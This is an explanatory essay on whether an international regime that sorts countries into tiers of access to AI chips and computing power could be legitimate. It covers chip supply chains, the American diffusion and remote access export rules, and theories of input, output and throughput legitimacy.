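# Unequal access to AI computing power: can an international regime sort countries into tiers and still be legitimate?

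## What does it mean to sort countries into tiers of access to computing power?

Computing power, or compute, is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres, and OECD's *The geography of AI compute* counts both the hardware and the software that goes with it. A few companies in a few countries make the most advanced of these chips, so those countries' governments can decide who else receives them. An access tier is a class of countries subject to the same rules for obtaining advanced chips, computing services or AI models. A tiered regime has at least a privileged class with almost unrestricted access and a restricted class whose access the rules cap, license or deny.

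### What the chips do, and who makes them

To train a model, a developer runs large amounts of data through it and adjusts its internal numerical values, called weights, until its outputs are good enough. Training takes hundreds or thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once, wired together in data centres that draw megawatts of electricity. Running a finished model, called inference, takes far less hardware per query but happens every time someone uses the system. Cloud providers and researchers interviewed for *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, explained that a developer can usually send a training job to another continent without much loss of performance. But a voice assistant that answers from another continent is noticeably slow, so providers place chips for inference closer to users and can often use older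 ones.

Training the most advanced AI models is expensive. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, cite a forecast that training a leading model will cost $1 billion by 2027. The hardware alone in Colossus, the American company xAI's supercomputer, had cost more than $7 billion by June 2025, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). The report also projects that five American technology companies will spend over $750 billion in 2026, more than Argentina's annual output, mostly on this kind of infrastructure.

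Only a few companies operate at several successive stages of the chip supply chain. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design most of the chips that developers use for training. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates them and, according to *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026), makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that project the finest circuit patterns onto silicon, which cost $220 million or more each. Samsung and SK Hynix, in South Korea, specialise in the memory chips. Newcomers must pay the up-front cost and compete with factories that are more productive because they have already made more chips. Entry is slow, but it does happen. The World Bank reports that a Malaysian firm launched a home-grown AI chip in August 2025, after the country had spent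 decades assembling and testing other companies' chips.

Rationing is possible because of this narrowness and because chips are physical. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, but chips have to be shipped across borders, and a building with thousands of them needs a power supply that is hard to hide. A government with legal authority over one indispensable company can therefore block sales to a buyer anywhere in the world. But no single government has authority over all the indispensable companies. The United States has authority over the chip designers, the Netherlands has authority over ASML, and China produces 99% of the world's gallium, a metal that high-performance semiconductors need. Any durable system of rationing has to involve several states, which is one reason the question is international.

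There is some evidence that rationing works, at least in the public cloud market. Lehdonvirta and colleagues listed every region in which six large American and Chinese cloud companies offered GPUs in October 2023. China had 27 such regions and the United States had 22, but none of the regions in China offered the Nvidia H100, then the best chip for training, which American rules barred from export to China. The census could not cover private clusters, where one interviewee thought any smuggled chips would end up.

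### Where the compute is

The United States has most of the world's AI computing power by every recent measure of capacity, and its share looks set to grow. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) inventories 9,946 data centres and identifies those built for AI from public evidence about their power supply, cooling and hardware. It finds 13.8 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide in 2024, 67% of it in the United States. Announced plans would bring the total to 48.5 gigawatts by 2030, with 73% in the United States, about 5% in China and 3% in the United Kingdom. The ten largest national markets would hold 93%. AI electricity demand in Malaysia and India grows eight- to tenfold in the same projection, but this hardly changes the distribution between countries.

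That inventory probably understates China's share because it can only include what operators and officials disclose. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which measured large machines by performance instead of power supply, put the United States' share at around 75% and China's at around 15% in March 2025. Its coverage of China is also weak.

Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026) puts Africa and Latin America together at 3% of global AI compute capacity. An industry speaker quoted in The Guardian Nigeria's *African infrastructure boom fails to close global 'compute' gap* estimated Africa's share at roughly 0.2%. Such estimates depend heavily on what counts as AI compute, so the exact figures are unreliable, but they agree on the order of magnitude. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) counts more than 140 data centres on the continent, 64 of them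 in South Africa. But according to iAfrica, a study by University of Oxford researchers found centres equipped for AI in only one African country, South Africa, which had four, all foreign-owned.

Latin America has a larger base. UNDP's *Data in the Clouds, Centers on the Ground* reports that Latin America and the Caribbean have 4.8% of the world's data centres of all kinds, compared with 38.5% for the United States. The number of data centres is a poor guide to computing power, since China has only 3.7% of them but ranks second in capacity. W.Media's *Latin America is growing data center capacity faster than any other region* cites figures from the property firm CBRE showing that data-centre inventory in the region's four main city markets rose 41.3% in the year to early 2026, more than in North America's largest markets.

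Press and consultancy accounts of the Oxford group's work differ slightly on how many countries host AI compute. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* gives 32, ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* gives 33, and Deloitte's *Tech sovereignty* gives 34, of which 24 have compute fit for training. The earlier census, from 2023, shows the pattern better. It found 17 jurisdictions with chips suited to training, which the researchers called the Compute North. Another 13, the Compute South, had only older chips suited to running models. These included Taiwan, where the world's best chips are made. Every other country fell into a Compute Desert, with no public cloud GPUs from the six companies in the census.

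The Decoder adds that more than 150 countries have virtually no access to the compute that training requires. This is too strong if "access" means any use at all, because a developer in Nairobi can rent a machine in Virginia. A country can also host data centres that it does not own. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, attributes 56% of the investment in AI projects to American operators and lists no identifiable operator for another quarter.

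### Why a poor country is not necessarily in a tier

These figures describe inequality, not tiers, and export rules did not cause most of it. In the poorest countries, Ereli argues, the barriers are mainly material: unreliable electricity, limited connectivity, few trained engineers and too little capital. Okolo and Raji note that only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet. Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that export controls cannot explain why countries other than China also hosted mostly older chips in 2023. They suggest two other possible causes. New chips may go to the manufacturer's home market first and spread later. Or, because the first large AI developers happened to be American, cloud companies may have concentrated their best machines near them, and economies of scale may then have kept the machines there. The gap should narrow over time if delay is the main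 cause, but it may last if the main cause is economies of scale.

Unequal access to chips is discrimination when the rules treat identical orders differently depending on the buyer's country. Suppose a company has found the money and the electricity, and orders ten thousand advanced chips. If the order needs a licence that an identical order from a neighbouring country does not, the company's country is in a restricted tier. If the only remaining obstacle is Nvidia's waiting list, the country is behind because it was poor or late. Money and power stations can reduce that inequality, but discrimination ends only if the rules change or the country's standing under them does.

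A country can suffer from either without the other. Several Gulf states have abundant capital and cheap energy, yet in 2025 they obtained chips through deals between governments, in which, as Ereli describes them, Washington bundled chip access with security guarantees, investment commitments and political alignment. A poor country on good terms with Washington might face no legal limit at all and still have no chips. (Ereli himself sorts the world into three "tiers", but he means levels of productive capacity. Here the word always refers to a legal class.)

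The test makes this line look cleaner than it is. Chip-making is concentrated partly because of policy, since governments that could afford large subsidies gave them to their own manufacturers. And a cap far above what a country can use today doesn't constrain it now, but once the country grows enough to reach the cap, the rule preserves a gap that poverty created. States with few chips may therefore care about a restriction that does not yet bind them.

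### Three bases for a tier

A regime that sorts countries needs a criterion. Broadly, it can sort them by who they are, what they do, or what they have joined.

Criteria based on identity include alliances, regions and dates, and a country cannot change tiers under them through good behaviour. The American diffusion rule of January 2025 put close allies in its top tier, adversaries in its bottom tier and most of the world in between. The government never enforced the rule and has since rescinded it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 used a date. It recognises the five countries that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states and binds all its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons.

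A country's conduct can change its tier. A regime might grant fuller access to any country that guards its data centres against theft, accepts inspections, or uses its own export controls to stop chips from leaking to third parties. TechRepublic's *Global Divide* gives a small commercial example, relaying a New York Times report that an Emirati firm agreed to avoid Chinese technology in exchange for Nvidia chips. A regime could set the same condition for whole countries. Much would then depend on who judges whether a country has met it.

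When tiers are based on membership, a country gains access by signing a treaty open to all or by joining a club that chooses its members. The Pax Silica Declaration, an American-led statement on securing the supply chain for AI, could become the core of such a club if access to chips came to depend on signing it. The World Bank observes that the declaration's signatories share strong defence, economic and trade ties with the United States, so a tier based on membership would, at least at first, look much like one based on alliance.

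### What exactly a regime can ration

Access can mean owning chips, renting computing power, or using finished models, and a regime can allow a country generous access of one kind while denying it another.

Owning chips, or at least having them on national territory, gives a government the most control. It can decide who uses them and regulate what they are used for. Lehdonvirta and colleagues give the example of a state that requires an audit of data and algorithms before a training run can begin. A country without chips has no comparable point at which to intervene.

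Renting computing power is cheaper and quicker because cloud companies sell it by the hour. African companies and researchers have mostly worked this way, using data centres in Europe and the United States. The drawback is that renters depend on foreign providers. *Compute as Power* (Connerly, 2026) reports that speakers at a Duke University event worried that countries relying on others' infrastructure lose bargaining power over price and access. The provider's government can also intervene. The American remote access rule of November 2026, for example, controls large-scale rental to companies from listed countries, wherever the chips are.

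Finished models are the most widely spread of the three. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) reports that more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 came from middle-income countries. Brookings cites a Microsoft estimate that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North (the richer, industrialised countries) used AI tools in late 2025, against 14.1% in the Global South (a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East). That gap is much smaller than the gap in hardware. Falling prices have helped models spread. Processing a million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, at the level of the first ChatGPT cost about $20 in late 2022 and $0.07 two years later.

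Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run on suitable hardware, make it harder to ration the use of AI, because a company can switch off its service in a country but cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. This effect may be weakening each year, since the World Bank reports that the open share of notable new models fell from 56% in 2020 to about 40% in 2025. Running an open model for a whole population also takes many chips, so access still depends partly on who may own or rent them.

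### The question and the main answers

A tiered international regime would give some states full access to advanced compute and others limited access. Some defenders of tiers think such a regime could be lawful and acceptable to the states it limits, because dangerous capabilities are safer when few states have them and the restricted states also gain from that safety. Others would accept tiers only on conditions, such as a share of the benefits, a say in the rules, a way to move up, or an end date for the restrictions. Critics argue that any tiered regime would turn a temporary technological lead into a permanent rank among states that are legally equal. Still others would drop the tiers and hold every country, including the United States and China, to the same limit.

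## How have American chip rules sorted countries so far?

The United States has sorted countries by their access to AI chips since 2022, through its own export regulations and without a treaty. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes these regulations. They apply outside the United States because the Bureau also claims authority over chips that foreign companies make with American technology. An exporter who sends an Nvidia H100 from Taiwan to Malaysia must therefore follow American rules.

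### Before 2025: a limited list of restricted countries

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security began to require a licence for advanced chips sent to China, because it expected the Chinese government to use them for weapons design and mass surveillance. A year later it extended the requirement to more countries. According to the Bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), it chose them from three lists in its existing regulations: Country Groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (countries under an American arms embargo). A country on one of these lists was exempt if it also appeared in A:5 or A:6, two groups of favoured countries. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) lists Armenia, Azerbaijan and Bahrain among the countries that were not exempt.

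The Bureau classified companies as well as countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates that, since November 2023, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau has needed a licence wherever it operates. A Chinese company could not avoid the restriction by opening a data centre in Poland, but Polish, Malaysian and Brazilian companies could import any number of chips into their home countries without a licence.

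### The diffusion rule of January 2025

The diffusion rule, which the Biden administration published in its last days, required a licence for advanced chips sent to any country, then exempted some countries and set quotas for most of the rest. Earlier controls were meant to keep even small numbers of chips from a few governments. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that large numbers of chips carried some risk almost anywhere, because a buyer might pass them on to China or fail to protect the models trained on them. It also wanted American companies to keep their lead in AI.

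Eighteen partners received nearly free access: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company from one of these places could buy chips there without a licence once it certified that it would follow certain conditions. The Bureau said it chose these partners because their governments had taken measures to stop advanced technology from leaking to third parties, and because their economies would encourage companies to use AI in ways that served the security and foreign policy interests they shared with the United States. A country can meet the first test through good conduct, but the second comes close to a requirement that it be an ally.

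Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the eighteen. The other seventeen, including Poland, Austria and Greece, fell into the middle group, although all 27 belong to a single market. Their records in older export-control arrangements do not explain the split. The country table in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 740* has six favourable groups, four of them based on international arrangements to control weapons and sensitive technology. Austria, the Czech Republic and Greece each appear in five of the six, as many as Belgium and France, which were among the eighteen. The Bureau had created a new, smaller group within its existing list of trusted countries.

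Every country that was neither a partner nor barred went into the middle group by default, so the Bureau did not need a reason to put a country there. Switzerland and Israel were in it, along with India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia.

The rule gave each country in the middle group an allocation of chips it could buy over the whole period from 2025 to 2027. The allocation was 790 million in total processing performance (TPP), the US government's measure of a chip's computing power. An H100 rates about 16,000 TPP, so this is about 49,000 H100s. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls* rounds this to 50,000. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, had the same allocation as Luxembourg.

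The cap was less absolute than it looks, because two kinds of purchase had separate limits:

- A single buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.
- A company that accepted strict security conditions could apply for approved status and get its own allocation in each country, separate from the national one. This started at 633 million TPP in early 2025 and rose to 5.06 billion in 2027, or about 316,000 H100s.

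By 2027, one approved company could have held more than six times as many chips in a country as all the licensed buyers there combined. The Bureau of Industry and Security sized these company allocations to keep even the best-placed companies from the middle group about twelve months behind the cluster it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. A country could also obtain a higher national allocation by giving assurances to Washington, but the list of such countries in the Bureau's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) was empty.

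The United States ranked above its eighteen partners. Companies from any of these nineteen countries could apply for a single approval to build data centres almost anywhere. In return, they could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the nineteen, and no more than 7% in any one country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States, so even the partners together could have hosted no more than half of it.

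Macau and the countries in Group D:5 were in the bottom tier. The Bureau kept its existing strict rules for them, under which it would normally refuse a licence (a "presumption of denial"). Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* names the 22 countries, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also Haiti, the Central African Republic and South Sudan. The Bureau justifies the controls by the risk that military and intelligence services might use advanced AI to plan operations or watch their citizens. This fits China far better than Haiti, which was presumably barred from AI chips only because it was already on the arms embargo list.

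### From a rule nobody enforced to a draft nobody adopted

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that the Commerce Department called the requirements burdensome and a threat to American innovation. Chipmakers had lobbied against them. The European Commission had objected to "second-tier status" for dozens of countries and welcomed the decision.

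The rule nevertheless stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the Bureau told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule and promised a formal rescission and a replacement. The regulations still required a licence for every country, but the Bureau demanded one only for the countries and companies that had needed one before 2025. Poland and Malaysia regained their earlier freedom, but only through an enforcement policy that the Bureau could have reversed without writing a new rule.

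In late February 2026 the Commerce Department sent a possible replacement to other agencies for review. It graded obligations by the size of the order. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, which relies on Reuters, describes three levels:

- Orders of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300s, a newer and more powerful chip than the H100, would get quick approval.
- Buyers of medium-sized clusters would need permission before they even applied for a licence, and would have to disclose what they were doing with the chips and admit American inspectors.
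- An organisation that wanted 200,000 or more in one country would need its government to negotiate with Washington and give security assurances. It would also have to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States.

The draft, as reported, would mostly not have put countries in tiers. An order for 1,000 chips from Nairobi would have faced the same requirements as one from Berlin. The draft would still have treated the United States differently from every other country, since a company building in Texas does not need an export licence. At the top level, the outcome would have depended on what each government could offer in a negotiation, which favours rich countries and close partners even when the written rule is the same for all.

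The draft disappeared from the government's tracking system in March 2026. An American official told Reuters it had been an early draft, not settled policy. The Commerce Department kept working on new rules, but the rule it issued in November went back to lists of countries.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally rescinded the diffusion rule, ending its quotas, its list of eighteen partners and its control on model weights. But as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, the new rule restored the older licence requirements for countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It also kept the provision that extends American authority to foreign-made chips sent anywhere in the world, and it added several new distinctions.

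The rule is named for the part that covers rented computing power. A Chinese company could not import H100s, but it could rent time on them in a third country. Now a supplier needs a licence to send chips to any data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP, the power of about 750 H100s, to companies with headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. Linked data centres count together towards this limit, which also applies to chips that an operator bought before it took on such customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the threshold is less than half of what the diffusion rule let a single buyer import without a licence. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

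This control treats all data-centre operators alike, and WilmerHale notes that American operators get no exemption. It distinguishes only among their customers, by nationality. Its legal basis under American law is uncertain. The Bureau used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export, and it had asked Congress to extend its authority to remote access, which Congress has not done.

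The rule also now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the same reason for all five, a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that someone there may pass the chips on to a forbidden user. Officials decide applications case by case. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, they consider how well the country's export controls work and how closely it cooperates with the Bureau on enforcement.

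The licence requirement does not apply if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided that the supplier reports its shipments to the Bureau every month. Microsoft can therefore import ten thousand chips into Kuala Lumpur without a licence, while a Malaysian cloud company there would need one. The risk of diversion may well be lower with a large American company, which has more to lose in an American court. But the exemption also gives American companies a commercial advantage over local ones in the five countries.

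The United Arab Emirates has separate terms. Until July 2026 it was in Groups D:3 and D:4, and its D:4 status meant that chip exports there required a licence. The Bureau then moved it to Group A:5, whose members normally need none. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) justifies the move by citing military cooperation against Iran, Emirati investment of more than $1 trillion in the United States, and the export controls the Emirates have built up. Yet the Bureau kept the licence requirement for chips and waived it only for Emirati government agencies and companies on an approved list, so most private Emirati companies remain restricted. Two Emirati AI companies are on the list, but they must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the November rule includes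 these separate terms.

Lastly, the rules distinguish among companies that design chips. When a factory such as TSMC's makes an advanced chip for a customer, American rules presume that it is a restricted AI chip, and the factory needs a licence to ship it unless it can overcome that presumption. This is easier if the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status. Holland & Knight explain that only designers from Taiwan or from countries in Groups A:1 and A:5 can now be authorized. Group A:1 contains nearly all members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which states coordinate their controls on arms and sensitive goods. Israel is in neither group, so an Israeli designer must obtain approved status individually or face the licence requirement. A country's classification therefore affects its chances of developing a chip industry as well as its ability to buy chips.

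### Four countries under three sets of rules

The table shows what a local company needed in order to import advanced chips for a data centre in its own country.

| Country | Before 2025 | Diffusion rule (never enforced) | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | No licence | Middle group: licences within a national allocation of about 49,000 H100s | No licence |
| Malaysia | No licence | Middle group: same allocation as Poland | Licence, decided case by case; US-headquartered companies exempt |
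| Brazil | No licence | Middle group: same allocation as Poland | Licence, decided case by case; US-headquartered companies exempt |
| China | Licence, normally refused | Licence, normally refused | Licence, decided case by case for some chips; large-scale rental abroad also needs a licence |

Poland, Malaysia and Brazil had the same status under the first two sets of rules but no longer do. Poland has regained the position it had before 2025, and its chip designers can qualify for authorized status because it belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, while Malaysia and Brazil do not. Whether Malaysian and Brazilian buyers are better off than under the diffusion rule depends on the size of the order. A Malaysian university that wanted a hundred H100s would not have needed a licence under that rule, but it needs one now because the exception for small orders is gone. A Malaysian company that wanted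 60,000 no longer faces a numerical cap, although officials can still refuse it a licence.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips rated below 21,000 TPP, including Nvidia's H200, when they are sent to China or Macau. One condition limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). To buy an H200, companies in Shanghai and São Paulo now both need a licence that officials decide on case by case. The conditions for the Chinese company are much stricter, but the rules for the two countries are closer in form than they were under the diffusion rule.

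### Why there are still classes

The three named tiers are gone, and far fewer countries are restricted. The diffusion rule would have capped more than a hundred. Most of them, including nearly all of Africa, can now buy chips without a licence if they can pay for them. For many, removing the cap makes little practical difference because it was far above what they could use. The countries on the new list are more likely to be affected by their restrictions. Malaysia, for example, is on the list and is building data centres quickly.

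American chip rules treat companies differently depending on their country. An Indonesian company needs a licence for an order that a Polish one can place freely, whatever precautions each has taken. The rules now put countries in at least four legal positions. In most countries, companies need no licence, while in some, local companies need one but American companies do not. The United Arab Emirates has its own approved list, and companies from the D:5 countries face restrictions wherever they operate.

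The criteria are also more mixed than before. The arms embargo list sorts countries by their political relations with Washington. The risk of diversion depends on conduct, at least in principle, and the status of chip designers depends partly on membership in an international arrangement. It would be hard to say what a country must do to reach the best position, because different parts of the regulations have different requirements.

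The United States applies all these criteria alone and can change them quickly. The Secretary of Commerce can add a country to the list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Under the rule, a country that tolerates evasion may also face import restrictions or a "downgrading" of its export-control status. Governments can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, two months after it took effect, because American law exempts export controls from the usual requirement to consult the public first. A country that needs no licence today, such as Poland, therefore has no guarantee that it will not need one next year.

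## What would make an unequal regime legitimate?

The United States can change a country's access to chips without that country's agreement, and critics call such power illegitimate. Buchanan and Keohane distinguish two senses of legitimacy in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing violations. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has this right. A survey of governments could show whether a tiered regime was legitimate in the sociological sense, but not whether it had the right to rule, because governments sometimes accept bad arrangements and reject good ones.

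Belief in a regime's legitimacy still matters in practice. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf argues that it leads people to follow rules they dislike, so governments need much less policing. In *Legitimacy in the Multilevel European Polity* (Scharpf, 2009), he adds that rules need this support more when they demand greater sacrifice and less when people can opt out. The diffusion rule's national cap would have demanded far more of Malaysia than of a country with no large data centres. It would have demanded less of both if another supplier had sold comparable chips.

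### Why obedience does not prove acceptance

The international system has no central power that can enforce its rules, so scholars have long asked why states follow them. Hurd, in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, distinguishes three reasons: fear of punishment (coercion), gain from obeying (self-interest), and the belief that the rule-maker has a right to be obeyed (legitimacy).

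Suppose an Indonesian company applies for an American licence, receives its chips and meets every condition. It may comply because it fears losing its supply, because it thinks good chips are worth the paperwork, or because its managers think the licensing system is justified. An American official who inspects the data centre will see the same conduct in all three cases.

Some reasons for obeying disappear when circumstances change. If a Chinese manufacturer offers equally good chips, a company that obeyed out of self-interest no longer has a reason to, and if inspections stop, neither does one that obeyed out of fear. Buchanan and Keohane expect support that rests on moral reasons to be more stable. They compare it to belonging to a club, where a member who has agreed to the rules has a reason to follow even those she thinks pointless.

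A regime that begins with coercion can still become legitimate. Hurd, quoted by E-IR, a website on international relations, writes that most social structures grow out of coercion or self-interest but may later acquire a separate basis of legitimacy. Years of compliance with a tiered regime would not show that it had become legitimate, because states might still be complying under coercion or out of self-interest.

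### Input, output and throughput

Scharpf divides the arguments for democratic authority into two kinds, based on Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Input legitimacy comes from people's say in making the rules that bind them. Output legitimacy comes from how well the rules solve problems that people cannot solve individually, through markets or through voluntary cooperation. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998), he stresses that output legitimacy also requires government not to sacrifice minorities to the majority, or the public to officials and their friends.

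Both kinds of argument assume that the people who make the rules are roughly the people who live under them. Scharpf's example of a mismatch is the German central bank, whose interest rates could raise unemployment in France, where nobody had authorised them. Chip rules have the same problem, because American voters can remove a US government whose export policy they dislike, but Malaysian and Brazilian voters cannot.

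A world vote on chip limits would not necessarily solve this. Scharpf argues that a minority has reason to accept defeat only if it shares a political community with the majority and trusts the majority to care about its welfare. He borrows the legal scholar Joseph Weiler's example of Germany annexing Denmark and offering the Danes full representation in the German parliament. The Danes would have votes, but they would not regard the majority's decisions as their own. India might take a similar view of a cap that a world assembly imposed over its objections.

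The alternative is negotiation, in which every state must agree. Scharpf uses a small model to show what this can achieve. In it, three countries face a problem they can only solve together. The status quo is at 0 on a line, and the three workable solutions are at 1, 3 and 5. Country A prefers the solution at 1, B the one at 3 and C the one at 5. Each country's loss is the distance between the outcome and the solution it prefers.

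- With no agreement, the losses are 1, 3 and 5, or 9 in total.
- At 1, they are 0, 2 and 4, or 6 in total. All three countries would accept this.
- At 3, they are 2, 0 and 2, or only 4 in total. But A would lose more than it does now, so it would refuse.

If B and C each pay A one unit, A's net loss at 3 falls to zero, and B and C still do better than at 1. In a compute regime, A might be a country that wants light limits, and the payment might be money or computing time.

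Scharpf concludes that a country can fairly demand a negotiated result that is better for it than its best alternative to an agreement, and as close to its own aims as the other parties' positions allow. This standard is weak when one party controls the others' alternatives. If the United States can cut off chips to any country that refuses to sign, even a very poor treaty is better for that country than refusing.

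Vivien Schmidt, a political scientist at Boston University, added a third kind of legitimacy, which depends on what happens between input and output. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) calls it throughput legitimacy and describes it as governing *with* the people, through open and accountable procedures. *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (Schmidt, 2019) lists five criteria: efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to the interests affected. These criteria can conflict, since an agency that fully explained every refused licence, for example, might teach smugglers how it detects them.

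Schmidt argues that only some of the three kinds of legitimacy can make up for a lack of the others. Good results may make up for a weak say in decisions, and a strong say may make up for poor results. Good procedure cannot make up for a lack of either, but bad procedure can damage both. She cites the European Commission under Jacques Santer, which resigned in 1999 over charges of nepotism and abusive contracting. The scandal obscured the Commission's achievements, including its work on enlarging the Union. A chip regime with prompt, courteous and consistent licensing officers would therefore still lack legitimacy if the restricted states had no say and gained nothing.

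### A standard for global institutions

Scharpf and Schmidt wrote mainly about the European Union, which has a parliament and a court. Buchanan and Keohane wanted a standard of legitimacy for looser bodies, such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the UN Security Council. They set it lower than full justice because states disagree about what justice requires, and progress towards it needs working institutions. They therefore think an institution can be unjust in some respects and still deserve support. On this view, unequal tiers alone do not make a regime illegitimate.

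Buchanan and Keohane reject the idea that an institution is legitimate whenever states have consented to it. Many governments violate their own citizens' rights, and Buchanan and Keohane argue that the consent of such governments cannot make an institution legitimate. Consent by weak democracies is not enough either, because it is often barely voluntary. A small trading country suffers serious harm if it stays out of the WTO, and so would a country that refused to join the only regime through which it could buy advanced chips.

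Buchanan and Keohane's standard has three substantive criteria. The first, minimal moral acceptability, requires that an institution not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating the least disputed human rights, such as physical security, subsistence and freedom from servitude. A quota on chips does not obviously violate any of these. But Buchanan and Keohane allow that the threats to basic interests change over time, so a country whose hospitals came to depend on advanced AI would have a stronger complaint.

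The second criterion, comparative benefit, requires an institution to provide benefits that states could not otherwise obtain. Its legitimacy is in doubt if a feasible alternative would do significantly better without an excessively burdensome transition. A tiered regime must therefore compare well with feasible alternatives as well as with having no regime.

An institution must also have integrity, meaning that its conduct broadly matches its declared procedures and goals. Buchanan and Keohane cite the political scientist Randall Stone, who found that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund relaxed its lending conditions for countries with powerful patrons. A compute regime would have the same fault if it claimed to sort countries by security standards but promoted those that invested most in the United States.

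They add a further criterion, the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. They treat this as a strong presumption and do not give each such state a veto. They suggest that states could keep their consent current by periodically reaffirming the founding treaty.

This condition is a problem for a compute regime because it gives weight to the consent of democracies whose access is restricted but not to the consent of China, whose cooperation any global regime would probably need. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written mostly by Chinese institutions, calls for a system centred on the United Nations in which all countries are represented. A regime could meet Buchanan and Keohane's standard and still be illegitimate to China. They would answer that requiring universal consent gives dictatorships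 a veto over useful institutions. They may be right about whose consent matters morally, but their answer does not explain how a regime could get cooperation from a government that is not a democracy.

Finally, outsiders need a way to check all this. Buchanan and Keohane want institutions to justify their most important policies in public and to release enough information for critics to challenge them. They argue that if an institution persistently refuses, outsiders have reason to presume it is illegitimate, much as a buyer distrusts a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car.

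### Can good results excuse exclusion?

Defenders of tiers can argue that safety matters more than participation. If advanced chips can help a state or a terrorist group cause catastrophic harm, limits protect everyone, including countries that had no part in setting them. Waiting for every government to agree might mean having no limits at all.

Scharpf's work gives this argument some support. In a later German essay, he writes that he would now rank output legitimacy above input legitimacy, because the basic justification for any government is that it solves problems people cannot solve without one. He acknowledges that some colleagues think even ranking the two equally distorts democracy. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni, in *On Democracy and "Public Interest" in the EU*, relay his point that democracies already leave many decisions to bodies that voters do not control, such as constitutional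 courts and central banks. A technical agency that rationed chips might seem to be another such body.

But a central bank's independence comes from an earlier political decision. Scharpf notes that national governments and parliaments openly debated and approved the powers of the European Central Bank. Restricted states have never delegated their chip policy to the United States. An international agency could claim this kind of authority only if those states had helped create it.

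Governments may also disagree about whether a regime's results are good. The diffusion rule had two aims, security and American companies' lead in AI. An Indian minister might share the first and see the second as a drawback. Even where governments agree on the goal, they may disagree about how much economic growth to give up for a small reduction in risk. If the privileged states choose the measure of success, they can declare the regime successful while the restricted states get little that they value.

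Buchanan and Keohane therefore insist that people outside an institution must be able to contest its goals and decide to whom it should answer. They observe that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its largest donors. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) apply a similar standard to AI in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that both the procedures and the outcomes of AI governance have to meet ideals such as democracy and justice, so safe outcomes alone would not be enough.

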